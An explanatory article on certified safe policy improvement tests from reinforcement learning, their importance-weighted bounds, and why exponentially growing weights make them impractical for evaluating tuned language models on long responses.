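# Why certified policy improvement tests break down for language models

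## Certified improvement tests and language models as policies

A certified policy improvement test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether to replace one decision rule with another. Given stored data, a proposed replacement and an error rate fixed in advance, the test either accepts the replacement or does not. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to collect reward. Companies now use reinforcement learning to tune language models too, and they must decide whether each newly tuned model is good enough to replace the one in service.

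### The terms in one example

Suppose a retailer uses a language model to answer customers' messages, such as "my parcel never arrived". The retailer later records a 1 if the model's reply settled the complaint and a 0 if it did not. Engineers have tuned a copy of the model and want to replace the original with it.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Both models are policies because each assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the message and the reply so far. The policy also includes sampling settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens these probabilities, so the same network at a different temperature is a different policy. Identical parameters can also give slightly different token probabilities in the program that generates text and the program that trains the model, as Lambert (2025)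 points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on tuning language models.

A *trajectory* is the full record of one run. Here it consists of the customer's message, the model's reply and the *reward*, which is 0 or 1. The *expected reward* of a policy π, written J(π), is the average reward over the messages customers send and the randomness in the model's replies. Suppose it is 0.70 for the old model and 0.73 for the tuned one. The retailer doesn't know these values and can only estimate them from samples.

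The model in service is the *baseline policy*, and the tuned copy is the *candidate policy*. The *logging policy* is the model that produced the stored conversations. This is often the baseline, but if the logs come from a model the retailer retired last spring, it is that older model.

### Why test a policy without running it

The obvious way to compare the two models is to let the tuned one talk to customers for a week, but in some fields nobody would accept an equivalent trial. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lists automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol, control of neural prostheses and patient diagnosis, along with news recommendation and marketing. A bad propofol policy could harm a patient, while a bad policy in the paper's own case study, an advertising problem, would only lose clicks. The policy in that study chose between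 two classes of advertisement 20 times per user, in a simulator trained on data from a large company's website.

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) had algorithms learn how much insulin a simulated person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. An algorithm without a safety test often returned dosing rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The version with a safety test never did so in 200 trials. The penalty probably failed because an algorithm that picks the policy that scores best on limited data will often pick one that scored well by chance.

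In all these settings, you can learn what an action does, such as giving a dose, only by taking it. The tests therefore use old data and weight each logged reward by how likely the candidate policy is to take the logged actions, relative to the policy that produced the data.

Language models fit this setting less well. The retailer can have the tuned model write ten thousand replies to old messages without sending any of them. It can't see how customers would react to unsent replies, so the scores would have to come from a human rater, an automatic check or another model.

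### The guarantee

Write π_b for the baseline. The test promises that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the test returns a policy } \pi \text{ with } J(\pi) < J(\pi_b)\big) \le \delta,$$

where the user picks δ, commonly 0.05. If the data don't support accepting the candidate, the answer is *No Solution Found* and the baseline stays. That answer never counts as an error.

The 2019 paper on insulin writes the same guarantee as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. Setting g to the baseline's expected reward minus the new policy's gives a guarantee of non-degradation. Only D is random in this formula, so δ describes the procedure across the datasets it might have received, not the probability that a particular returned model is worse than the baseline. Suppose a lab tests 100 candidates, each on fresh data, and 90 of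 them are worse than the baseline. At δ = 0.05, up to 4.5 of those 90 pass on average. If only three of the ten good candidates pass, most of the accepted models can be worse than the baseline even though the guarantee holds.

A procedure that always returns No Solution Found also satisfies the formula, but it is useless. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) therefore reports both the *mistake rate*, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, and the *improvement rate*, the probability of returning a strictly better one. The guarantee bounds only the mistake rate. A test's practical usefulness depends on its improvement rate with the amount of data realistically available.

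The promise also depends on the future resembling the past. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), who set out the test in its standard form in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, warn that their guarantees become approximate if the environment drifts. If the retailer starts selling in a new country, for example, it can no longer rely much on its 5%.

A certificate of improvement also applies only to the average. Suppose the tuned model settles 75% of complaints instead of 70% on most messages, but only 30% on the 5% of messages written in Polish. Its expected reward is 0.7275, above the original 0.70, so a certificate of improvement would be correct. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves more generally that a limit on average degradation in fine-tuning is compatible with a model getting worse on a nontrivial fraction of safety prompts.

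Researchers have already applied tests of this type to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a candidate model on one part of the data, uses the rest to compute an upper bound on its unsafe behaviour, and returns No Solution Found when it cannot satisfy the safety constraint with high confidence.

### What "no worse" can mean

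The literature uses the word "safe" for at least three different promises.

*Exact non-degradation* is the standard above, J(π) ≥ J(π_b), with no slack. It is demanding even for candidates that meet it. If the tuned model is exactly as good as the old one, a valid test will accept it at most about 5% of the time, however much data the retailer collects, because there is no improvement to find.

*Non-degradation within a tolerance* requires only that J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, for some small ζ. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) states it in this form, again with probability at least 1 − δ. With ζ = 0.02, a candidate as good as the baseline will pass once there is enough data, but a candidate at 0.69 may also pass against the retailer's baseline of 0.70. These losses can accumulate. If ten releases in a row each lose the permitted 0.02, the retailer falls from 0.70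 to 0.50 even though every guarantee was met.

An *absolute threshold* requires J(π) ≥ ρ₋, where ρ₋ is a number the user supplies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* formally guarantees this condition. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set ρ₋ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance, which does not quite guarantee non-degradation because the estimate can be too low. For example, from 1,000 logged conversations the retailer might easily estimate 0.68 for a baseline whose true value is 0.70 (the standard error is about 0.015). A candidate with a true value of 0.69 would then clear the threshold while being worse than the model it replaces.

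A test can bound the performance of each policy separately and require the candidate's worst case to beat the baseline's best case, or it can bound the difference directly. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) argues for bounding the difference, because the separate comparison is so conservative that under large uncertainty the baseline can fail the test when compared with itself. Much of the uncertainty, such as how patient customers are, affects both policies alike and cancels in the difference.

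### Two readings of text generation

To apply any of this to a language model, we must first define what counts as an action. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising the training of language models, gives both standard definitions.

In the token reading, each token is an action. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the model picks one of the V tokens in its vocabulary. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the next situation as the old text with the chosen token appended, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. The number of decisions, the *horizon* T, is the length of the response in tokens.

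In the whole-response reading, the model makes a single decision, where the prompt is the situation, the complete response is the action, and the action receives one reward. In reinforcement learning, a one-shot choice like this is called a bandit problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the action space as all possible responses to a prompt. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^T possible responses of exactly T tokens.

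The advertising policy chose between two actions at each of 20 steps, so it had 2^20, or about a million, possible action sequences. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens. That length is short by current standards. Lambert puts answers to hard reasoning problems at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens.

The two readings assign the same probability to a response. In general, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of the starting situation, times the policy's probability of each action, times the environment's probability of each resulting situation. For text the last set of factors are all 1, because appending a token has only one possible result. Given a prompt x, what remains for a response y is

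$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the old model begins its reply with "Refund" with probability 0.6 and then continues with "sent" with probability 0.5. The two-token reply "Refund sent" has probability 0.30, whether we treat it as two successive choices or as one choice among all possible replies. If the tuned model's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the reply's probability rises to 0.72. The *token ratios*, new probability over old, are 1.5 and 1.6. Their product is 2.4, which equals the ratio for the whole reply, 0.72/0.30.

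This product is the *importance weight* of the response, which the original tests use to reweight logged rewards. Treating the response as a single action reduces the nominal horizon from T to 1 but doesn't change the weight. The weight is still this product when the model calls outside tools in the middle of a response. A tool's output may be random, but its probability given the same call is the same under both models, so it cancels in the ratio.

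The readings do differ in training. Rafailov and colleagues note an oddity in the usual method, which trains the reward model as if the whole response were one action but then optimises the language model token by token. This mismatch makes no difference to a test of expected reward as long as the reward is assigned to the finished response.

### Scores and preferences

*Reward data* attach a number to each response, such as the retailer's 0 or 1, a rating from 1 to 5, or the result of checking a mathematical answer. *Preference data* record which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. Lambert describes comparisons as the more common way of collecting human feedback, partly because it is far easier for people to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces also let judges rate how strong the preference is (an early one at Anthropic used an eight-point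 scale), but training usually reduces the rating to a binary signal. The preferred answer may still be a bad one, since both may be wrong.

The usual link between the two kinds of data is the *Bradley-Terry* formula, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to y₂ in terms of their rewards r:

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preferences, so comparisons alone can't determine the level of the reward, and an absolute threshold such as 0.70 has no meaning for them. A policy can still be compared with the baseline, because the arbitrary constant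 for each prompt cancels. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) states its guarantee in this relative form. Given only a preference dataset, the probability of returning a policy worse than a chosen initial one, under an unobserved true reward, is at most δ.

### How far apart two policies are

Three measures recur in this literature for the distance between a candidate policy π_c and a logging policy π_b. Let w = π_c/π_b be the importance weight of an outcome.

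- The *KL divergence* is the average of ln w when the candidate generates the outcomes. Its unit is the nat.
- The *chi-square divergence* is the average of (w − 1)² when the logging policy generates them. Since w averages to 1 under the logging policy (provided it can produce everything the candidate can), this is the variance of the weight.
- The *total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any one event.

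Suppose every reply offers either a refund or a voucher, and compare two possible changes to the retailer's model.

| Share of replies offering a voucher | Weight of a refund | Weight of a voucher | KL | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises from 20% to 50% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| rises from 1% to 10% | 0.909 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

Going from 1% to 10% is the smaller change when measured by KL or total variation, but the larger one when measured by chi-square. This is because chi-square squares the weights, and a reply that the old model almost never wrote now has a weight of 10.

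When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two policies' expected rewards cannot differ by more than the total variation between them. Engineers usually watch KL, since the standard training objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the tuned model's KL divergence from its starting point. KL also depends on the order of the policies, and swapping the two in the first row lowers it from 0.22 to 0.19. Chi-square matters most for a test on logged data, because the variance of the weights largely determines how many logged responses the test needs. If the old model never offers vouchers, both KL and chi-square are infinite, while total variation is only the share of vouchers in the new model's replies. A modest KL during training is therefore weak evidence that the old model's logs are enough to evaluate the new one.

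## How the original test works on short problems

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed the original test in two papers. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* computes a lower confidence bound on one policy's expected reward from data that other policies produced. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* applies that bound at the end of an automatic search for a better policy. The full procedure has five steps.

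1. Put a fifth of the logged trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for a single candidate policy, using only the training set.
3. Take each trajectory in the test set and multiply its *return* (its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) by its importance weight.
4. From these weighted returns, compute a number that lies below the candidate's expected return with probability at least 1 − δ.
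5. If that number reaches the user's threshold ρ₋, return the candidate. If not, return No Solution Found.

### Why only one candidate reaches the test data

Suppose the retailer's engineers tune 20 models, all slightly worse than the threshold, and test each one at δ = 0.05. If the tests err independently, the chance that at least one bad model passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Even with two models, the error rate can be as high as 2δ. An automatic search is worse because it compares thousands of policies and keeps whichever happens to score best. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that extends both papers, reports error rates well above the permitted level when the same data is used to choose and test a policy.

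Splitting the data solves this. The search chooses one candidate using only the training set, so the test trajectories have no influence on the choice. The test then makes a single comparison, with error rate at most δ. This bound holds however the search worked, even if the engineers tried ten thousand models on the training set. A careless search only makes the test more likely to return No Solution Found.

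Thomas and colleagues also design the search to avoid policies that look excellent but would be hard to certify. For each policy, the search uses the training set to predict the lower bound that the test set will give. The policy's score is its estimated return if the predicted bound exceeds ρ₋, and the predicted bound otherwise. With few training trajectories, the search still overfits and picks candidates that fail the test, so Thomas and colleagues add cross-validation to decide how far the candidate may move from the initial policy.

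### Why weighted returns have the right mean

Let p_b(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the logging policy, p_c(τ) its probability under the candidate, and R(τ) its return. The importance weight is w(τ) = p_c(τ)/p_b(τ). The average weighted return under the logging policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_b[wR] = \sum_{\tau:\,p_b(\tau)>0} p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_c(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_{\tau:\,p_b(\tau)>0} p_c(\tau)\,R(\tau) = J(\pi_c).$$

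The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves the candidate's own expected return.

For example, the retailer's new model offers vouchers in 50% of replies, up from 20%, and refunds in the rest. Refunds settle 60% of complaints and vouchers settle 80%. In 1,000 logged replies from the old model, we expect 480 successful refunds, each with weight 0.625, and 160 successful vouchers, each with weight 2.5. The weighted total is 300 + 400 = 700, so the estimated success rate is 0.70. This equals the new model's true success rate (half of 0.6 plus half of 0.8), compared with 0.64 for the old model.

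The last equality in the formula requires the logging policy to give nonzero probability to everything the candidate might do. If it doesn't, the sum leaves out some trajectories. Since returns are never negative, this can only make the sum too small, so a lower bound computed from it is still valid but looser.

Weighted returns can have the correct mean even when most of them are far from it. Thomas's dissertation gives an example on a gridworld, a 4 × 4 board where an agent moves up, down, left or right for at most 100 steps. The logging policy moved at random, and the candidate was considerably better. Across 500,000 logged trajectories, the mean weighted return was 0.900, which matched the candidate's true value to three decimal places. But over 70% of the weighted returns were approximately zero, and the largest was 68. A small sample will usually give an estimate that is too low, and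 occasionally one that is far too high.

### Cutting off the large values

To turn the sample mean into a lower bound, we have to subtract a margin for bad luck. In Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for this, the margin for n values between 0 and b is

$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here b is the largest possible weighted return, even if it never occurs. In the gridworld example it is about 8.9 × 10^59, so no feasible amount of data would help.

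Thomas and colleagues replace each weighted return X with Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c. With c = 100, a weighted return of 300 counts as 100. Y is never larger than X, so the mean of Y is at most the mean of X, which is at most J(π_c). Any lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore also a lower bound on J(π_c). Y also conveniently lies between 0 and c.

The argument depends on returns being non-negative. If a return could be −1, a trajectory with weight 300 would contribute −300, and capping contributions from above would not change that. Capping the weight at 100 would be worse, because it would raise the contribution to −100, and the "lower bound" might then exceed the true mean. The method therefore first rescales returns to between 0 and 1.

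The final bound applies an *empirical Bernstein* inequality, which uses the sample variance as well as the sample mean, to the capped values. When every trajectory has the same threshold, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi_c) \;\ge\; \bar{Y} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where Ȳ and V̂ are the sample mean and sample variance of the capped returns. The range c now appears divided by n instead of by √n. A high threshold inflates the last term, while a low one removes too much of the mean.

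The proof treats c as a constant, so c can't depend on the returns used to compute the bound. The 2015 papers use 5% of the returns to choose c and the other 95% to compute the bound. Thomas compares this with an independent 2013 method by Bottou and colleagues, which sets weights above a threshold to zero. That method chooses the threshold from the same data it uses for the bound, so its guarantee is only approximate. It still gave looser bounds in Thomas's experiments.

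### Four bounds on the same data

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill ahead, so it has to reverse up the slope behind it to gain speed. At each step the policy chooses forward, reverse or neither.

Thomas and colleagues collected 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps from a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a better one. The mean weighted return was 0.191. The largest they observed was about 316, and the largest possible was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. The bounds below imply a maximum of about 1.5 billion, so the printed exponent is probably a little high. Either maximum corresponds to a probability ratio of just under 3 at each of 20 steps.

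| Method | How it handles large values | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | Caps them at c | 0.154 |
| Anderson | Uses the largest value observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Uses the largest value possible, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | Uses the largest value possible, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

The true value must lie between 0 and 1, so the two negative bounds provide no information. Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole distribution of the sample, does reasonably well, but it requires all the data to come from a single logging policy. The best threshold for the truncated bound was around 100. At that value, the term containing c lowers the bound by only about 0.009, and most of the gap between 0.191 and 0.154 comes from the variance and the removed tail.

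The advertising problem needed much more data. Over 20 decisions per user, the logging policy earned 0.0765 clicks on average and the candidate 0.086, a 12% improvement. With two million logged users the truncated bound reached 0.077, just enough to certify the candidate, and with five million it reached 0.0803. The test needs this many users because it never runs the candidate. In an ordinary trial, showing each policy to about 11,000 users would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the same 5% error rate, if clicks are roughly independent.

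The dissertation repeats the exercise with another company's data and only ten decisions per user. Data from 100,000 users were enough to place the candidate's click rate above 0.447%, compared with 0.432% for the main logging policy. The shorter horizon probably helped, but Thomas also used a better form of weighting and a different site.

### Safe and semi-safe tests

The truncated bound makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, so its margins are wide. Thomas and colleagues also try two common approximations. Student's *t-test* subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the sample mean (about 1.645 standard errors for a large sample at δ = 0.05). It assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. The *bootstrap* draws 2,000 new samples from the weighted returns, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means to estimate how far the original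 mean might be from the true mean. The paper uses a version called BCa, which also corrects for bias and skew.

In the original paper, an algorithm is *safe* if its error rate is at most δ, assuming only that the environment is stable. It is *semi-safe* if that guarantee also requires one reasonable but false assumption, such as normality. In a simulation with skewed data and 100,000 trials, the truncated bound produced no errors. The t-test's error rate started well below 5% and approached it as the sample size grew, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% throughout. In the dissertation's rerun with a million trials, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

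One huge weighted return M in a sample of n raises the mean by M/n, but it also raises the standard error by about M/n. The t-test subtracts 1.645 times the standard error from the mean, so its lower bound falls. This makes the test cautious, because an extreme return tends to block a candidate instead of letting it through. For some distributions, however, the error rate does exceed δ.

Part of the paper's case for semi-safe tests is that real environments drift, so the assumption of stability may be more wrong than the assumption of normality. That is plausible for a website whose visitors change every week. The argument is weaker when the environment is fixed, because then only the normal approximation can break the guarantee.

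In the dissertation, Thomas also paired the bootstrap with *self-normalised* weights, which divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by n. When the candidate was worse than the logging policy and data were scarce, the lower bound exceeded the candidate's true value far more than 5% of the time. With so little data, this estimator mostly reflects the logging policy's performance. Thomas replies that such a bound rarely exceeds the logging policy's value, so it will seldom lead anyone to conclude that the candidate is better. This argument holds for a test that allows no degradation, but not for one with a tolerance, where a bound slightly below the baseline's performance is enough to pass.

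### How much data an improvement took

Thomas and colleagues ran their improvement experiments at δ = 0.05 on a gridworld, Mountain Car and an advertising problem. The gridworld had only ten steps, four possible moves, a reward of −1 per step and a decent handcrafted starting policy.

On Mountain Car, the strict bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It produced improvements with 900, or with 400 when combined with cross-validation. With 5,000 trajectories, the strict bound, the t-test and the bootstrap all led to an optimal policy. The bootstrap needed the least data and could certify improvements from as few as 50 trajectories.

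The researchers then counted how often each method wrongly accepted a policy. They found no errors in the gridworld or advertising experiments, and error rates below 0.6% on Mountain Car, against an allowed 5%. The rates were low partly because the bounds are conservative. They were also low because accepting a good candidate is never an error, and a sensible search proposes mostly good candidates on easy problems. The advertising experiment also had only ten trials, compared with 100 for each of the other tasks.

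These numbers were a surprise at the time. Thomas writes that the project began with little hope of success, and that the first experiments needed millions of trajectories for a problem with two states and two actions. He also cites an algorithm that guarantees a policy close to the best possible, which needed about 10^17 time steps on a similar gridworld. His own method found an improvement in about 10^3. But the two guarantees aren't equivalent, because his allows the algorithm to return No Solution Found forever. The dissertation therefore replaces the name "high confidence policy improvement", which wrongly suggested that an improvement was likely, with "safe policy improvement".

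### Repeating the test

A company will usually want to improve its policy more than once. *Daedalus*, the incremental version of the algorithm, keeps a list of accepted policies and runs whichever one it predicts to be best. After each batch of new trajectories, it adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, then searches for another candidate and tests it. When it accepts a policy, it discards the old test data.

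Each round has an error rate of at most δ, so over k rounds the probability of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ. (The 2015 paper prints 2δ here, but the dissertation gives kδ.) At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and guarantees nothing about the whole sequence. To keep the total at 5% over 20 rounds, the user could run each test at δ = 0.0025. By the formula for the truncated bound, that requires about 1.8 times as much test data for the same margins, which is a modest increase.

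The experiments used a variant, *Daedalus2*, that never discards test data, so its test set keeps growing. The strict guarantee lasts only until the first change of policy. After that, old test results have influenced which policy collected the new data, and therefore which candidate comes next, yet the algorithm tests that candidate partly on the same old data. The researchers judge this effect to be small compared with the slack in their bounds, and their measured error rates support this.

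Repetition also made the search more efficient. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories in a single batch, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached a mean return of about 0.6. Daedalus2 reached 0.7 to 0.86 from the same number of trajectories, because each accepted policy collected data that was more useful for finding the next one.

### Testing the difference directly

The 2015 method compares a candidate with a fixed number. *Policy Learning with Abstention*, which builds on it, also splits the data into training and test sets, but it directly bounds the candidate's advantage over the baseline. It covers a single choice between two treatments, such as whether to give a patient a drug.

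The method first finds a set of policies that all perform nearly as well as the best one on the training data. Where these policies disagree about a patient, the learner may abstain, and the final candidate does whatever the baseline would do. On the test data the method then estimates the difference in value between candidate and baseline, and accepts the candidate if

$$\hat{\Delta} - z_{1-\delta/k}\,\frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{n}} > 0,$$

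where Δ̂ is the estimated difference, σ̂ is its standard deviation per patient, and z is a quantile of the normal distribution.

Patients for whom the two policies agree contribute zero to the difference, whatever their outcomes. If the candidate overrides the baseline for one patient in ten, only those patients add noise, whereas every patient adds noise in a test against a fixed threshold.

The k in the formula is the number of candidates the method tests, which differ in how strongly the learner favours abstaining. The method divides δ among them, which is called a *Bonferroni correction*. With five candidates and δ = 0.05, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.33. The same test set can therefore be used to test several candidates if the user counts them in advance and accepts a wider margin. The method is semi-safe in the 2015 terminology because it uses a normal quantile.

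In simulations, the mistake rate stayed at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions. With about 1,000 samples or more, the method found improvements more often than either of the 2015 variants it was compared with. With 500 or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better. The theory assumes that the logging policy gives each treatment at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 10%, no weight can exceed 10.

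### Few steps, few actions and similar policies

Every success so far involved a short sequence of choices among a few options. If a logging policy picks evenly between two advertisements, the ratio at each step is at most 2, so the largest possible weight after 20 steps is 2^20, about a million. With four equally likely moves, the limit is the same after ten steps and rises to 1.6 × 10^60 after 100.

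Thomas shortened Mountain Car in his dissertation by making the car repeat each chosen action for 20 time steps, so the best policy reaches the goal in 5 decisions instead of 100. He did this because the bounds that depend on the largest possible weight were causing numerical overflow.

Similarity between the policies can matter even more than trajectory length. The dissertation compares several pairs of policies on the 100-step gridworld. In one pair, the logging policy and the candidate almost always chose nearly the same action in each position, and every estimator worked well despite the 100 steps. In another pair, the trajectory that mattered most for evaluating the candidate had a probability of about 1.4 × 10^−47 under the logging policy. After four million logged trajectories, even the better estimators' estimates had barely moved from the logging policy's value of about 0.90 towards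 the candidate's true value of 0.97. Thomas concludes that existing methods cannot yet handle problems with particularly long trajectories and very different policies.

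## How importance weights grow with response length and vocabulary

The importance weight of a response is the product of its token ratios, of which there may be thousands. Even if each ratio is close to 1, the product usually isn't, and its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the response. A test that works for 20 advertising decisions can therefore fail for a reply of a thousand tokens.

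### The second moment of the weight

Let u_t be the token ratio at position t, so that w = u₁u₂…u_T. Given the text so far, u_t has a mean of 1 under the logging policy, just as the whole weight does. Suppose that its variance given that text is always c. The mean of u_t² is then 1 + c. Write w_t for the product of the first t ratios. The earlier text determines w_{t−1}, so

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w_t^2] = \mathbb{E}_b\big[w_{t-1}^2\,\mathbb{E}_b[u_t^2 \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}]\big] = (1+c)\,\mathbb{E}_b[w_{t-1}^2].$$

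Starting from w₀ = 1 and applying this T times gives

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w^2] = (1+c)^T.$$

The chi-square divergence between the two models is this number minus 1.

Suppose the retailer's old model chooses between two words at every position with probabilities of 50% each, and the tuned model does so with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, so c = 0.01. For c = 0.001, the tuned model's probabilities would be about 51.6% and 48.4%, a change few readers would notice.

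| Second moment of the weight | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.001 | 2.7 | 54 | 22,000 |
| c = 0.01 | 21,000 | 2 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^43 |

The squared standard error of the mean weight is roughly the second moment divided by the number of logged replies. To get a standard error of 0.01 in the 55/45 example, the retailer would need about 210 million logged replies of 1,000 tokens, or 2 × 10^21 replies of 4,000 tokens. If c is ten times smaller, replies can be about ten times longer with the same variance.

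### Almost every weight is close to zero

The mean weight under the logging policy is 1 at any length, but the mean *logarithm* of the weight is negative. This mean logarithm equals minus the KL divergence from the logging policy to the candidate, and it falls as the response gets longer. In the 55/45 example, each token adds 0.095 to ln w or subtracts 0.105, with equal probability. The average change is −0.005 per token, or −5 after 1,000 tokens and −20 after 4,000.

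A typical logged reply of 1,000 tokens therefore has a weight of about 0.007, and about 95% of logged replies of that length have weights below 1. Fewer than one in a thousand contain the tuned model's favoured word at least 550 times, but those replies contribute half of the mean weight. At 4,000 tokens, the typical weight is 2 × 10^−9, and half of the mean comes from about one reply in seven billion. With 10,000 logged replies of that length, the retailer would usually find a mean weight of about 0.005 instead of the true mean of 1.

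### How many logged responses are enough

The second moment overstates the problem somewhat, because a few extremely rare responses can dominate the variance while contributing little to the mean. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give a more accurate criterion in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*. Let L be the KL divergence from the candidate to the logging policy, which is the average of ln w when the *candidate* writes the responses. If ln w usually stays close to L under the candidate, then about e^L logged responses are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate.

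A typical reply from the candidate has a weight of about e^L, so the candidate writes it about e^L times as often as the logging policy does. Such replies make up most of the candidate's output but only about one in every e^L logged replies. A sample of far fewer than e^L logged replies therefore probably contains none of them.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the average error of the weighted estimate Ĵ from n = e^(L+t) responses, where t ≥ 0:

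$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat{J} - J(\pi_c)| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr{}_c(\ln w > L + t/2)}.$$

With only n = e^(L−t) responses, the mean weight w̄ is likely to fall short of 1. For any ε between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\bar{w} \ge 1-\varepsilon) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{\Pr_c(\ln w \le L - t/2)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

In the 55/45 example with 10,000 tokens, L is 50 nats and ln w has a standard deviation of about 10 under the candidate. Setting t = 40 gives 24,000 logged replies, and by the second inequality their mean weight has less than a 5% chance of reaching half its true value. The result is less precise for shorter replies. At 4,000 tokens, L is 20 and the standard deviation is 6.3, so e^20 could be wrong by a factor of several hundred in either direction.

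| KL from candidate to logging policy | Responses needed, about e^KL | Reply length at which the 55/45 model reaches it | Time to log them at a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 150 | 1,000 tokens | 13 seconds |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | 2,000 tokens | 32 minutes |
| 20 nats | 490 million | 4,000 tokens | 16 months |
| 50 nats | 5 × 10^21 | 10,000 tokens | 14 trillion years |

These are the sizes at which the estimate starts to work. Telling a success rate of 0.73 from one of 0.70 takes more.

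When the ratios vary little, each token adds about c/2 to the KL divergence and multiplies the second moment by about e^c. A sample size based on the variance is therefore roughly the square of one based on KL (21,000 against 150 at 1,000 tokens). The two criteria agree more closely in simulations of rare events, where Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, find that both give the same rates of growth as the events become rarer. For language models, both sample sizes grow exponentially with length if each token adds the same amount of divergence.

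The necessity half of the theorem also concerns the worst case, a reward that equals 1 for every response. Other rewards might need less data. For example, if a reward depended only on the first word, the rest of the response would not matter.

### Measured divergences between tuned models and their starting points

The KL divergence between two models' whole responses is the expected sum of their token-level divergences (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025). Many papers instead report a per-token average, which can look small even when the total is large. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000.

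*Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model on its own scored answers. The paper estimates each value from 100 examples, and the values are large enough that they appear to be sums over whole responses, measured in nats.

| Divergence from starting model to tuned model | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B |
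|---|---|---|
| GRPO, following instructions | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GRPO, multiple-choice questions | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| GRPO, arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | 34.9 |
| Supervised, following instructions | 61.1 | 47.8 |
| Supervised, multiple-choice questions | 48.4 | 9.2 |
| Supervised, arithmetic puzzles | 1,254.7 | 846.6 |

These values are measured in the opposite direction from the theorem's L. Each is the negative of the mean log weight, so it describes the typical logged response. For the Llama model tuned with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, a typical response from the starting model would have a weight of about e^−70.6, or 2 × 10^−31. The two directions give nearly equal values when the changes are small and spread out (5.01 and 5.03 nats in the 55/45 example at 1,000 tokens), but they can differ a lot otherwise.

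If L is of similar size, logs from the starting model would easily be enough to test the four smallest GRPO changes, but they would be useless for the puzzles and insufficient for most of the supervised models. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that the two methods differ because reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions with low KL divergence from the starting model, whereas supervised training can pull the model towards whatever answers it is given.

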